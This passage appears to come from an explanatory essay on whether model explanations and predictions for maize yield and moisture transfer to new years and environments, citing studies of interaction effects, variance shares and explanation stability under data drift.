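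This result makes it harder to attribute the poor transfer for yield to the method alone, or to the change of hybrids alone, since both analyses used the same kind of genetic scale in the same project. The slope for moisture was somewhat easier to measure, with a reliability of 0.843, but reliability had been a poor guide to the yield results. Moisture may depend on fewer things. It is closely related to how early a hybrid matures, whereas yield depends on almost everything that happens to the plant. Lopez-Cruz and colleagues found a similar contrast between flowering time and yield. When they left out a whole year, the correlation between predicted and observed values within each environment was about 0.7 for flowering dates and less than 0.3 for yield.

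Moisture is only one other quantity, though, and the researchers had set no expected directions for it. The moisture result shows that a genotype-dependent explanation can transfer well, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Whether the predictions transfer too

Agreement between explanations and accurate prediction can each occur without the other. In the heating example, demand falls as temperature rises and doesn't depend on daylight, both in model A and in the town with insulated houses, so the two explanations have a cosine of 1. Yet model A overestimates demand in that town on cold days. Models A and B make identical predictions in their home town, but their explanations have a cosine of 0 because A uses only temperature and B uses only daylight.

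Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi don't report predictive accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether models with more stable explanations also predict new years better. Without an accuracy figure, it's hard to know how much we can learn about maize from the explanations, since an inaccurate model is unreliable evidence about the process behind the data. The study is also observational, so even an effect that appears every year may not be causal.

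Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis (2026) measured accuracy directly on these trials in *Structured multimodal deep learning improves genomic prediction in future environments*. They trained separate neural networks to predict the effects of the hybrid, the environment and the interaction between them. The sum of the predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the held-out 2022 yields. But for new hybrids in new environments, the interaction network's predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the interactions estimated from the trials. Noise in those estimates would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.51.

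In environments included in its training data, the interaction network performed about as well on new hybrids as on hybrids it had been trained on. Its performance fell in new environments. This is consistent with the poor transfer of the genotype-dependent explanation, although the two studies define the interaction differently and neither tested the other's model.

Good overall accuracy was possible because interactions explain little of the variation in yield. Potze and colleagues attribute 59.5 per cent of the variation to the environment, 9.2 per cent to interactions and 5.2 per cent to the hybrid, with most of the rest unexplained. In the 2022 contest that Washburn and colleagues describe, the second-place team didn't explicitly use any genetic data, although its environmental data indirectly contained some genetic information.

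A model like that could help forecast a region's harvest, but it would be far less useful to a breeder, who has to choose between hybrids for the same field. Within a single environment, the predictions by Potze and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.38 with observed yields. A breeder who also wants to know why one hybrid does better than another needs the genotype-dependent explanation, which was the one that transferred badly.

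An explanation may be stable over time but give little information about a model's decisions. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows a model built from isolation trees, which flag unusual cases. The model's rankings of the predictors stayed similar from one period to the next, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, partly because the model didn't change. The study concludes that stable rankings don't establish whether the highly ranked predictors matter to the decisions, and it recommends tests that change the inputs. For maize, an analyst could fit a model to the earlier years, change the heat or water in its inputs to check whether its predictions move in the expected directions, and score the same model's predictions on the next harvest. Repeating this for several models and years would show whether models that meet more of the expectations also predict better.
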